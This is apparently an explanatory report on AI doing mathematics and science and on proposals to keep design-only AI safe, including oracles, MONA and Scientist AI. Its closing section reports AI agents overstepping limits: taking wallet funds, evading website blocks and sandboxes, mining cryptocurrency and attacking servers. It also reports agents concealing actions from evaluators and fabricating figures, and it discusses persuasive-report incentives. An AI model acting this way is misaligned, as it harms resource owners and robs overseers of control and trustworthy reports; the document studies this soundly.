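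The hardest problems can take far more computing. OpenAI said its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, took about 10,000 AI agents working in parallel for 88 hours. By contrast, Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか* reports that, according to a company spokesperson, nearly all of the October results came from one agent and one instruction, though some took several tries. Two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas and then spent about $15 million on computing. OpenAI denies their allegations, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). If the figure is right, the computing for this proof cost more than the $11.8 million that Sertkaya and colleagues estimate for a drug candidate's laboratory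 and animal tests.

### Checking a proof

A proof is useful only if people can tell that it is correct. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others.

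Only about 42% of the main results had a computer-checked Lean proof in late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). In October, The Economist had counted only 127 manuscripts with Lean code, according to The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026). The counts differ partly because one is of results and the other of manuscripts, and OpenAI had promised to add more Lean proofs over time. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

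Translating a proof into Lean can take longer than finding it. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem ran to 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the paper could cite. The Navier–Stokes solution took less time to formalise than to find. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports 88 hours for finding the solution and another 17 for formalising and verifying it.

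Even a valid Lean proof may leave work for people. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match the accompanying paper. Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. In October, the company also claimed a 1,147-page proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, which underpins much of particle physics, but a committee of five physicists is holding it back until they are convinced it is correct.

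An AI working on proofs may therefore need very little equipment and still compete for experts' attention. Experts can refuse to help. The Association for Human Mathematics has asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, and The Week reports that some researchers no longer list open questions at the end of their papers, in case AI systems pick them up. The October results depended heavily on published work, and the manuscripts cite one Kyoto mathematician, Osamu Fujino, 120 times. If mathematicians published less, future systems would have fewer ideas to build on, and extra computing might not make up for the loss.

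### Biology from other people's experiments

A shared archive built by biologists had already proved valuable to an AI system, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. In 2020, its predictions for many proteins were about as accurate as laboratory measurements, which can take months or years. DeepMind did this without a laboratory of its own. Training took a few weeks on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors, a small amount of computing even then.

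But DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that laboratories had been adding to since 1971. The archive's curators estimate that determining an average structure again would cost about $100,000, so replacing the training data would cost roughly $17 billion, more than private fusion companies have raised in the past six years. AlphaFold also compares each protein with related sequences from other organisms, and its accuracy drops when biologists know of fewer than about 30.

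AlphaFold is strong evidence that thought can replace new experiments once people have done enough similar ones. It is weaker evidence for fields that have no such archive of results. Amodei points out that biologists lack clean data more than data in general, because thousands of other processes in a cell can obscure the effect they want to measure.

Reports of an AI's discovery can leave out the earlier work it relied on. In a case from September 2026, Anthropic said that its AI model, Claude, had helped to discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen says that it had already studied the system in the laboratory for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Claude may still have contributed an important idea. But if the group is right, the discovery also relied on that research, and the computing Claude used would be a poor guide to what a similar discovery would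 need in a field that nobody had studied.

Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, needed new experiments from the start. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein to target and to propose molecules. It had a candidate ready for formal animal testing after about 18 months. In that time chemists made and tested fewer than 80 molecules, whereas conventional projects often make thousands. Better predictions seem to have replaced most of the usual laboratory work, but the company still had to make dozens of molecules to find one that worked well enough.

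Researchers then needed trials to learn what they could not learn from design alone. In a phase 2a trial published in 2025, 71 patients in China took rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could breathe out after a full breath rose by an average of 98 millilitres among the 18 on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 among the 17 on the placebo. The result is encouraging, but groups this small can differ by chance, and 12 weeks is a short time in a disease that progresses over years. If a larger trial was disappointing, the designers would need the patients' data to improve the molecule, so design may not end when trials begin.

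### Laboratories that an AI directs

In a closed-loop laboratory, an AI chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the AI uses the measurements to choose the next one. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described such a system in February 2026. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, and Ginkgo's robots tested more than 36,000 of them over six rounds. The best mixture made the protein at a 40% lower cost than the previous best method. People still loaded the materials, and the researchers showed the result for only one protein.

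GPT-5 got its result by testing thousands of mixtures in every round, which is very different from deducing physics from three frames of a falling apple. A more capable system might have needed fewer tests. But an AI that already has a fast robotic laboratory may find it easier to run another thousand tests than to develop a better theory, so it could have a reason to ask for more laboratory time even if it could eventually work out the answer by thinking.

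The quality of the measurements also matters. In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their automated laboratory had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and argued that the laboratory's software had misidentified many of the products and that none of the materials was new. An AI in this position might need better instruments or a human chemist's time before more experiments would help.

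### What fusion simulations can settle

Engineers can work out much of a fusion reactor's design on a computer where they understand the physics well, as they do for the forces on a magnet or the shape of a magnetic field. In 2022, DeepMind and Swiss researchers trained an AI controller entirely in a simulator. It then controlled the plasma's shape in a real tokamak in Lausanne.

Predicting how much energy a plasma will produce is harder. The National Ignition Facility in California, which squeezes tiny fuel capsules with lasers, began a campaign in 2009 after simulations indicated that it could reach ignition, the point at which the fuel heats itself. The campaign ended in 2012 without reaching it. Researchers spent another decade adjusting the lasers and capsules before a shot in December 2022 released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. By then, data from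 failed shots had supplied part of what the simulations were missing. Using a model that combined the two, the facility's scientists had estimated that the shot had a better than 70% chance of igniting.

Tokamak designers also rely on measurements from many earlier machines, commonly using formulas fitted to them to predict how well a new plasma will hold its heat. On standard assumptions, the designers of Commonwealth Fusion Systems' SPARC calculated in 2020 that it could produce about 11 times as much fusion power as the heating power it receives. They set its official goal at only twice the heating power, which leaves a lot of room for the plasma to perform worse than the formula predicts.

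An AI that had to finish designing the company's ARC power plants to a high standard would want SPARC built first, because building one fusion machine is part of designing the next.

Materials raise a similar problem. Fast neutrons from the plasma gradually damage a reactor's walls, and no existing test facility reproduces years of this damage at the intensity expected in a power plant. Europe is building one in Granada, Spain. Simulations can suggest which alloys might last, but an AI could not use them to guarantee a wall's lifetime, however long it ran them.

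### Which designs can an AI finish from existing data?

An AI can finish a design without new experiments if existing data cover similar cases, as they do for many protein structures. It can also do so if it can check the answer by computer, which is possible at least in principle for proofs.

| Design | What existing data and computing can provide | What may need new experiments |
|---|---|---|
| A proof | The whole proof, with checking by computer | Nothing, though experts may need to read it |
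| The shape of a protein with many known relatives | Usually a good prediction | Unusual proteins, and details that matter for a drug |
| A new drug | A target and a short list of molecules | Whether they work and are safe |
| A cheaper way to make a protein | Promising mixtures | The best mixture |
| A fusion power plant | Magnets, structures and parts of the control system | Plasma performance, wall materials and tritium production |

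To find a proof, an AI mainly needs a block of computing, which people can grant in advance and meter. It may want more if the search fails, but the work doesn't require years of access to anyone's equipment.

An AI designing a drug or a reactor needs equipment repeatedly, because each result affects what it should test next. Losing access halfway could leave it with a lot of data and no usable design. This gives it a reason to care about who will control the laboratory and whether they will renew its access. Because the experiments come in rounds, those people can also review the results after each round and decide whether to continue.

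## Is an AI safe if it only designs and people do the building?

An AI that only designs needs no building site, permit or trial patients, and people can refuse to use what it produces. That makes it safer than an AI that runs the whole project, but it can still have a reason to influence people. If it chooses between designs by predicting what will happen once people have read them, it has something to gain from their approval. A design can also be dangerous even if the AI has no interest in power, because the people who asked for the design may overlook what else it can do.

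### The case for design-only tasks

Suppose an AI's task ends when it hands over the drawings for a fusion plant. People then have to raise billions, persuade local authorities and find tritium, and regulators can still reject the design. Stealing money or deceiving local authorities would not improve the drawings, so an AI that cares only about the drawings has no reason to do either. It may still want computing power and test results for the design work.

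*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) makes a similar point about oracles, which can affect the world only through the person who asks the question. It favours oracles that work in a single domain, such as mathematics. Mathematics suits this arrangement particularly well because a computer can check a formal proof, so the AI doesn't have to persuade anybody that it is right.

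Nobody can check a drug by reading its formula, but animal tests and trials give people several chances to stop a bad one.

Richard Ngo, then working on AI governance, gave another reason for optimism in 2021. Evolution shaped human brains to compete with other people and hardly at all to do science. Training an AI on scientific problems would reverse that emphasis, so he thought AI systems would probably become far better than people at understanding the world before they became far better at seeking power.

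### A planner that only writes its plans down

Ngo defended this view in a series of text conversations with Yudkowsky, which Soares moderated. Ngo and Yudkowsky had a very demanding task in mind. Yudkowsky believed that whoever first built highly capable AI would have to use it to do something large enough to stop others from building a version that destroys the world, and his usual example was designing self-replicating nanomachines. Designing a cancer drug may be much less demanding. Yudkowsky also asked readers not to present any single point as his main one, because he chooses his arguments according to what the other person doubts.

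On 5 September 2021, Ngo suggested that solving intellectual problems is less dangerous than trying to achieve outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky answered that every output of an AI has effects in the world, whatever its programmers call the task. He also thought that the skills needed for science and for taking over the world have more in common than people realise. He gave the example of a system that learns to drive red cars, which will almost certainly be able to drive blue ones because the tasks are so similar.

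Ngo asked about an AI that makes much better plans than any person but only writes them down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked how the AI would select the plans. He said that if the AI designs a nanomachine, it makes no obvious difference to safety whether the AI sends the DNA sequence straight to a laboratory or a person retypes it into an email.

Ngo had predicted that Yudkowsky would give a different answer, that an AI trained on people's feedback about its plans would learn to write plans that earn good feedback instead of plans that are good. Yudkowsky agreed this would be a problem, but asked him to suppose that the designers avoid it and get exactly what they asked for. The AI would still write plans that, when people follow them, lead through a complicated world to a chosen result. In his view, the danger comes from "the work you're trying to do", and it remains whether a person,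 a machine or a time machine does the work.

Soares tried to make this clearer with the example of a plan for founding a company that works almost every time someone follows it. Such a plan would need ways to respond to whatever competitors did, perhaps by exploiting their psychological weaknesses. It would be formidable even if its writer wanted nothing.

This argument applies better to plans than to designs. An AI can design a superconducting magnet without anticipating anyone's reactions, because the design succeeds if the magnet holds the plasma. An AI planning how to get the plant licensed, funded and connected to the grid by 2035 has to anticipate how regulators and investors will react, and its plan will be better if it finds more effective ways to deal with them. People can therefore make a design-only task safer by asking the AI for the magnet design and making the plan themselves.

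Ngo proposed something similar, an AI that is allowed to give only a short, general description of a plan. Yudkowsky replied that he could easily write a safe program that prints an instruction to save the world. A short plan is only worth having if it was hard to find, and he thought the danger came from how hard the AI had to search for it.

### Two designs for a power plant

Yudkowsky's question about how the AI selects its plans also matters for projects much less ambitious than nanomachines. Suppose an AI must recommend one of two fusion plants. Design A would produce 0.9 gigawatts, but it is unfamiliar and has only a 30% chance of approval. Design B would produce 0.7 gigawatts and has an 80% chance. Each design's expected output is the power it would produce if built, multiplied by its chance of approval.

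| Recommendation | Output if built (gigawatts) | Chance of approval | Expected output (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 0.9 | 30% | 0.27 |
| Design B | 0.7 | 80% | 0.56 |
| Design A, with a report written to persuade | 0.9 | 70% | 0.63 |

An AI that scores designs on engineering merit recommends A, while one that scores them on expected real output recommends B. Scoring on expected output seems sensible, since an unapproved plant produces no electricity, but it also makes approval valuable to the AI. If the AI can raise A's chance of approval above 62% by writing the report differently, A scores higher than B. The score is the same whether the AI does this by explaining the design more clearly or by leaving out a weakness.

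The AI in this example never spends money, contacts an official or goes beyond its task. Its only influence is through the document that people asked it to write. If it scored designs on merit alone, it would gain nothing from writing a persuasive report, because design A would score 0.9 whatever the reviewers decided.

Scoring designs on approval alone would be worse than either alternative, just as asking for an approved drug is worse than asking for one that works. Training an AI on people's ratings of its designs comes close to doing this, and Ngo had predicted that Yudkowsky would raise this problem.

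Human engineers often, and rightly, take approval into account. If A's chance is low because it needs scarce fuel or because local people object to the site, the engineers can learn something from the figure about what they can build and what people want. An AI can use this information to choose between designs without using it to make its reports more persuasive. Its designers could have it estimate how likely reviewers would be to approve each plant after reading a complete and neutral account, and then have it give the reviewers that account. A persuasive report would no longer help, so A would stay at 0.27. The rule would also cover a plant with a fault that reviewers are unlikely to notice, because the estimate assumes that they know about it.

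Somebody still has to check that the account is complete, which is hard if only the AI fully understands the design. A simpler precaution is for the AI to hand over both designs, with the figures for each, and let people choose.

### Plans for imaginary situations

Later in the conversation, Ngo described a planner that receives a hypothetical situation and a goal from people and writes a plan to get from one to the other. He argued that such a system reasons about consequences without trying to bring any about, whereas a dangerous agent uses the same skills to pursue goals in its actual situation.

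Yudkowsky granted that a planner that cares only about imaginary cases was a coherent thing to build and might be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. Training might not produce such a planner, even if every case in training was imaginary. A plan that would kill its operators or corrupt their thinking in an imaginary case might do the same to its real operators. He also called the dangerous kind of planner "only one line of outer shell command away", because the system would become one, without any change inside it, if somebody described the real world to it as if it were hypothetical.

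An AI that designs a power plant for an invented country has nothing to gain by influencing the real regulator. But its design is useful only if the invented country resembles the real one. The closer the resemblance, the more likely a report written to sway the invented regulator would also sway the real one.

Ngo then asked whether training could lead an AI to spend 99% of its time on the technical problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky thought that an AI designing nanomachines would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. He also doubted that the AI's thinking would divide neatly into parts that people consider good and bad. Ngo replied that the most relevant systems are the first ones to surpass people, and that these might depart from pure goal-seeking in many ways, as people do. Even so, an AI that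 spent 1% of a year's work on manipulation would have more than three days for it, which is enough time to write something misleading.

### Why science is harder to make safe than theorem-proving

Yudkowsky was more hopeful about mathematics. He said that if a machine-readable proof of one theorem slightly beyond human reach would save the world, there would be a plausible way to produce one. People could build a system that memorises an enormous number of fairly shallow patterns and searches through them, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He wasn't sure this would work, but his view of intelligence didn't rule it out.

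Yudkowsky asked Ngo to guess why he thought science was so much thornier. Ngo guessed that people have to understand and judge scientific results, whereas a computer can check a proof. Yudkowsky agreed that this was one factor and added two more. An AI that does science has to form hypotheses about the real world, so it has to model that world. On many views of science, it also has to design experiments by searching for setups whose results will distinguish between hypotheses, which is already a kind of planning to cause particular effects.

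All three apply to a drug, because regulators must judge it, the AI must model patients' bodies, and someone has to decide what to test next. The first also applies partly to mathematics, since experts still have to judge whether a formal proof matches its paper.

Ngo thought that modelling the world was a matter of degree. In his view, a file of particle collider results is very different from the sights and sounds that reach a person's body, and an AI could learn from the file without becoming aware of itself. Yudkowsky conceded that an AI that works only on observations it had no part in producing might be less dangerous than an active scientist, though more dangerous than an AI doing mathematics. He warned that training could still produce an active scientist if that was a simple way to solve the problems, and he knew of no world-saving feat that needed only the ability to work on such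 observations.

The concession matters more for ordinary science than it did for their argument, because a project doesn't have to save the world to be worth doing. It covers AlphaFold, which learned from biologists' existing measurements, but not a drug or reactor that takes several rounds of experiments, if the AI chooses each round. People could choose the experiments themselves and give the AI only the results, though this would be slower. It would also offer little protection if they ran every test the AI hinted at.

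### What has happened since 2021

In a later conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo predicted that mathematics would turn out to be like Go, a board game that AI had mastered in the 2010s, and that an AI could therefore do it shallowly, though he expected this to take new techniques. Yudkowsky also sensed that mathematics was shallower than science. He was "pretty sure" that GPT-4 would not start producing reasonable and correct science papers, and he thought the same was largely true of GPT-5, which he imagined as GPT-3 with more layers and more training. He could not absolutely rule out that people would get such papers out of similar systems within five years, by any means, but he would have been surprised.

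His forecast about GPT-4 was right. The real GPT-5 was a poor test of his other forecast, because OpenAI had also trained it to reason step by step through reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results. By October 2026, about five years after the conversation, OpenAI had published its 722 mathematics manuscripts, most of them probably correct or repairable, but there is less evidence from biology.

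Ngo can point out that AI advanced in mathematics before experimental science, as he expected, and that people now get new proofs by asking for them. This suggests that a system can do work beyond most experts' reach when the task ends with a document. He can also say that the delay between the two has given people time to learn how to supervise such systems.

Yudkowsky can reply that the systems that succeeded are general-purpose models, not the narrow theorem-provers he had thought might be safe. GPT-6 Astra, which solved five of Erdős's problems, also writes code and converses with the public. That fits his comparison with red and blue cars, since the companies got the proofs from systems that can do much else. The companies also trained these systems partly by rewarding results, and he would expect that kind of training to produce goal-seeking.

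The evidence doesn't settle whether the proofs came from shallow or deep thought, which was the real disagreement. Yudkowsky had said he would be surprised by a scientist that had 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour. The thousands of agents that OpenAI ran on the Navier–Stokes problem somewhat resemble this, but their number doesn't show how deeply each one thought. The two men had agreed on a better test, which was to give a system problems slightly unlike those it learned from and see whether it fails. Unsolved problems are a fair version of that test. Astra failed on most of Erdős's problems, but it must have done more than recall answers to the few it solved.

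### An oracle that gains nothing from its readers

Several proposals try to remove the AI's reason to influence readers by changing what it is rewarded for. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assumed, as a worst case, that some possible answer would trick readers into releasing the AI, and that the AI would find this answer if it gained anything by doing so. They then designed a counterfactual oracle, which answers as if nobody will read what it writes.

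The oracle's users ask it to predict some quantity, F, such as a company's profit. Usually the system shuts down with no reward as soon as it has answered, and people read the answer afterwards. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" occurs. Nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system waits to learn the true value of F and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If o is the oracle's answer, its reward is

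R = I × S(F, o)

I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a scoring rule that makes an honest estimate the best answer, such as −(F − o)². The oracle can never raise its reward by writing a clever message to its readers, because it is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. But it doesn't know whether an erasure will occur, so it has to answer every question as well as it can.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. A prediction that people read was partly self-fulfilling, because the profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero in the cases where its prediction was erased but not in the others, because it had learned to predict what profits would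 be without its own influence.

The method is good for proofs, because a computer can check them while nobody reads them. It is much harder to use for drugs because, as Armstrong and O'Rourke point out, asking whether a treatment works produces useful answers only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. If erasures happened once in 100 questions, 1,000 questions about new drugs would require about ten trials, and people would have to run them without knowing the oracle's answers. The oracle also couldn't easily design a new reactor, because people can't build and test a design that is hidden from them. It is better suited to predicting how well existing designs would work.

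*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes erasing answers only in the "planning world", the model that the AI uses to choose its answer, so that people can read every real answer. But people then have to rely on the model to predict accurately what would happen if nobody read the answer, because there are no real erasures to test its predictions against.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which may choose only from a short list of answers that people consider safe. For example, it could pick the most promising of several research projects. People would fund its choice and another project chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. Its answers must be too short to contain a dangerous message, so it can't produce engineering drawings. Splitting a long answer between several oracles isn't safe unless people can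 check each part separately, because each oracle could supply part of a dangerous message.

### Rewarding each step by itself

Research usually takes many steps, so an AI can do something now to gain an advantage later. It might design an unnecessarily complicated component this month because it expects to get more laboratory time for it next month. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the later reward makes the AI more likely to repeat whatever it did earlier, even if nobody understands why it helped.

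In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The training is myopic in that rewards from later steps never reinforce earlier ones. To keep the AI useful, an overseer judges each step as it happens and rewards those that look valuable in the long run. The AI then learns to take steps whose purpose the overseer can see, and training does not reward it for the later results of a secret plan.

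The researchers tested MONA in simple settings, including a loan application task, small grid-like worlds, and a coding task in which a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. In the coding task, ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were easy to pass, while MONA did not, because the overseer judged the tests before anyone knew how well the program would work.

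MONA's main weakness for scientific work is that the overseer has to recognise a good step before seeing its results. An AI trained this way may never learn a brilliant strategy that looks pointless at first, and curing a disease that researchers have failed to cure for decades may require one. MONA also does little about deception within a single step. If the report on design A misleads the overseer, the AI is rewarded in that same step, so training it to ignore later rewards doesn't remove the incentive to mislead.

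### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed building Scientist AI, a powerful system with no goals of its own, to help researchers and guard against other AI agents. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues have since worked out the system's central part in much more detail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026).

This part, the Predictor, estimates how likely statements are to be true. Before training it, the developers label the data to separate facts from things people have said. A measurement counts as a fact, but a sentence from a website is recorded only as the fact that somebody wrote it. The Predictor should therefore learn to explain why people express desires, such as wanting to survive, without adopting those desires.

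The training also has to be "consequence-invariant", which means the developers may not reward or select a version of the Predictor because of what happens after people use its answers. They may not even choose between two versions by comparing how accurate their predictions were in use, because a prediction can come true by influencing people. The Predictor can still estimate what would happen if people read its answer, but its training never rewards it for making one outcome more likely than another.

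A separate program checks each answer before releasing it. It uses the Predictor to estimate how likely specific harms are if the answer is released, and withholds the answer if the risk is too much higher than it would be with no answer.

Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group with similar scores on the training objective, before training favours any of them. C is the most that training can multiply this share by. For example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many false answers that are consistent with each other, which a system is very unlikely to give by accident. They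 expect C to be small because training never rewards the harm.

These arguments concern a system that nobody has yet built in full, and nobody has measured R or C. Bengio and colleagues specify what labelling the data must achieve but don't supply a finished method. They also acknowledge that the Predictor might hold beliefs it cannot put into words, which its stated reasoning would not reveal.

A bigger concern for scientific projects is how people would use the Predictor. Someone could write a short program that generates a thousand reactor designs, asks the Predictor how much electricity each would produce once officials had read the accompanying report, and prints the one with the highest figure. Every answer from the Predictor would be honest, but the whole system would be scoring designs on expected output, so it would have the same reason to favour persuasive reports. This is very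 close to Yudkowsky's warning about the planner for imaginary situations. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees don't stop people from building the Predictor into an agent, and they leave the safety of such agents for other work. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system that also includes independent verification and controls on operation.

### A power generator that is also a bomb

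Even an AI with no reason to influence anyone can produce a disastrous design. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, a 2020 post by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, a man asks a future language model for a simple fusion generator that he can build in his garage. He doesn't ask whether anyone could easily turn it into a bomb. The model would say yes if he asked, but it has no reason to mention it otherwise. The generator works as he hoped, so he shares the plans online, and soon anybody can make a thermonuclear weapon at home.

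Nobody in this story seeks power, and the AI doesn't lie or exceed its task. Wentworth argues that a tool is only as safe as its user, and that people want powerful AI precisely for problems they don't understand well enough to know which questions to ask. People also can't take the plans back once they have published them.

Rohin Shah, who later helped develop MONA, replied that nothing is inherently safe, since even a knife is dangerous in a baby's hands. The usual case for tool AI is that it doesn't work against people, which would remove one kind of risk. Showing that other accidents are possible doesn't refute that case. Shah wanted an argument that the risk was large enough to deserve attention.

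Wentworth answered with a story about an aeroplane that had identical levers for the flaps and landing gear, side by side. Pilots kept pulling the wrong one when landing, until somebody put a small rubber wheel on the landing gear lever. He argued that designers have to get a built-in safeguard right only once, whereas relying on users creates a new risk with every use. If each user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing a disastrous flaw, the chance that at least one of 1,000 users misses one is about 63%.

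Shah found this clearer but still too strong. Accident rates have probably been falling for centuries as people have learned how accidents happen, and AI could help them learn faster. If the risk is 1% in the first year and falls by a tenth every year after that, the total risk never exceeds 10%, however long people use the technology. This is a fair reply for accidents that people survive and learn from, but it is less reassuring about an accident that nobody can undo, because the first serious mistake may come before anyone has learned much.

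Another commenter thought the story was about misuse, since it could happen even if AI systems did exactly what people wanted, and suggested tightly controlling who can use powerful models. The need for scarce resources can give an AI a reason to seek power, but it also limits what people can do with a dangerous design. For example, a garage fusion plant that needed tritium would run into the same shortage as a commercial one.

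Wentworth would prefer the AI itself to judge whether its designs are safe. That conflicts with some of the protections against manipulation. An AI that scores generators on engineering merit alone would hand over the bomb-like design, because the score ignores what strangers might do with it. To withhold the design, the AI has to consider what would happen after people read it, which is also what an AI does when it writes a report to persuade them. In Scientist AI, the Predictor only estimates the risks, and a separate program releases or withholds answers. But that program checks only for harms that somebody has specified, so a person would still have to think of the bomb risk in advance.

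## What have AI systems done to obtain resources during research and test tasks?

Since 2024, AI systems working on assigned tasks have taken running time, money, data and access to other people's computers without permission. In most of the reported cases, they seem to have done so to finish the task or get a better score. The largest cases happened in security tests, where breaking into software was part of the assignment, but several happened during ordinary research and programming.

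| Most likely reason | Task | What the AI obtained or tried to obtain | How often | Security test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task needed it | Machine-learning experiments (2024) | Two more hours of running time | At least one run | No |
| The task needed it | Testing a trading app (June 2026) | Test currency from a stranger's wallet | One run | No |
| The task needed it | Finding hospital statistics (June 2026) | 24 years of data from a website that had blocked it | At least one run | No |
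| The task seemed to need it | A hacking challenge (July 2026) | A programmer's approval of harmful code, among other things | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | Yes |
| A better score | Hacking exercises (July 2026) | Access to another company's servers | About 700 agents | Yes |
| Confusion about permission | Training a small language model quickly (2026) | A public place to post results | One post | No |
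| Unknown | Training on software tasks (2025) | Computing for cryptocurrency mining | Several training runs | No |

### Time, money and data for ordinary tasks

The earliest case in the table involved a system that researchers at the company Sakana AI and two universities built to automate machine-learning research. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes how the system thinks of ideas, writes code to test them, runs the experiments, and writes and reviews a paper about the results. The researchers limited how long each experiment could run. When one hit the two-hour limit, the system tried to change the limit to four hours instead of making its code faster, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026).

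The system was allowed to edit the code of its experiments, so this was a minor overstep. It was also designed to work without human help and had no obvious way to ask for more time, but it still treated a limit that people had set like any other code it could improve.

In June 2026, an OpenAI research model spent test tokens from somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet to complete a task. It had been asked to update a cryptocurrency trading app and run it on a test network, which charges small fees in a test currency with little real value. Nobody had given the model a wallet or permission to spend. It first tried to get free tokens from services for developers. When that failed, it searched 362 wallets whose passwords were public, found one with enough tokens and paid the fees from it. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that the model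 considered whether it had permission and decided that the public password and the tokens' lack of cash value made the spending acceptable. The model left the spending out of its final report.

The amount was trivial, and the model apparently spent only what the fees required. But it asked first and took the funds when asking failed, as the simple model of theft predicts for an AI that expects to get away with it. OpenAI was more concerned that the model had relied on its own estimate of the harm instead of the owner's permission. An AI working on a disease could reason the same way about another team's idle scanner or leftover tissue samples.

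OpenAI classed two other cases from that June as critical. In one, a model doing a research task tried to get hospital-bed data from a government website. The site blocked its request, but the model got around the controls and downloaded 24 years of data. The question of whether this was ethical came up several times in its reasoning, but it carried on. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) adds that a second AI model graded the answers and marked some correct without consistently objecting to how the first model had got the data. Training on those grades could have rewarded the intrusion.

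In the other critical case, OpenAI had asked a model to look up public information. The model got into an organisation's internal system, made changes and kept its access after those changes were undone. It downloaded 147,451 rows from private tables and didn't tell its evaluators, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*.

Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) describes another OpenAI model that used exposed login details without permission while answering a routine question about earnings in a California county. The model still couldn't find the figures, so it made them up. In September, the nonprofit Transluce reported that OpenAI agents had tried to hack public databases and an Australian government website to complete basic research tasks.

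None of these information-gathering tasks required the AI to build anything or win anyone's approval, so an AI asked only to design something could have the same incentive whenever the data it needs is private.

### Access and computing that the task did not need

In a fourth case from June 2026, an OpenAI agent worked in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. It knew it wasn't allowed to use the web, but it got outside services to perform the blocked operations. Financiarul reports that the agent kept developing this method after finding another way to answer the question, and even after finishing the task.

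This is harder to explain by need. The agent may have treated internet access as useful in itself, as instrumental convergence would suggest. Or it may have kept working on a problem it had already started, out of the same persistence that makes such models good at long tasks. One case isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper from a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, introduces ROME, a model trained for software engineering and other multi-step tasks. During training, the cloud provider's firewall raised alarms about traffic from the team's servers. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker, but the alarms recurred over several runs and coincided with the model's use of its tools. The team reported that the model had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted graphics processors to cryptocurrency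 mining, though its instructions mentioned neither.

The team called these actions side effects of reinforcement learning. Repairing software doesn't require cryptocurrency, so a need for resources doesn't explain the mining well. The model might have discovered mining by chance while trying out commands, or repeated something from the public code it was trained on. The case is good evidence that a model can divert computing power without being asked, but it gives little reason to think the model wanted money, since it had no evident use for any.

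He and colleagues (2025) tried to study such behaviour more systematically in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, gives language models written tasks and checks their answers for intermediate goals that nobody asked for. The researchers expected to find more of these in models trained by reinforcement learning to get results, such as OpenAI's o1, than in models trained mainly on people's ratings. In one early experiment, a model told to make money tried to copy itself. But a model might write that it would copy itself and not actually do it, so the cases in which models used real accounts and servers are stronger evidence.

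### Breaking in to understand the scorer

The largest case began on 8 July 2026, when OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in exploiting software weaknesses. OpenAI says the models were operating under reduced safeguards. The company had accidentally given many of the agents impossible exercises, and some of these agents looked for ways to cheat. Although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, they found one another through a shared software store and set up a message board.

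*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

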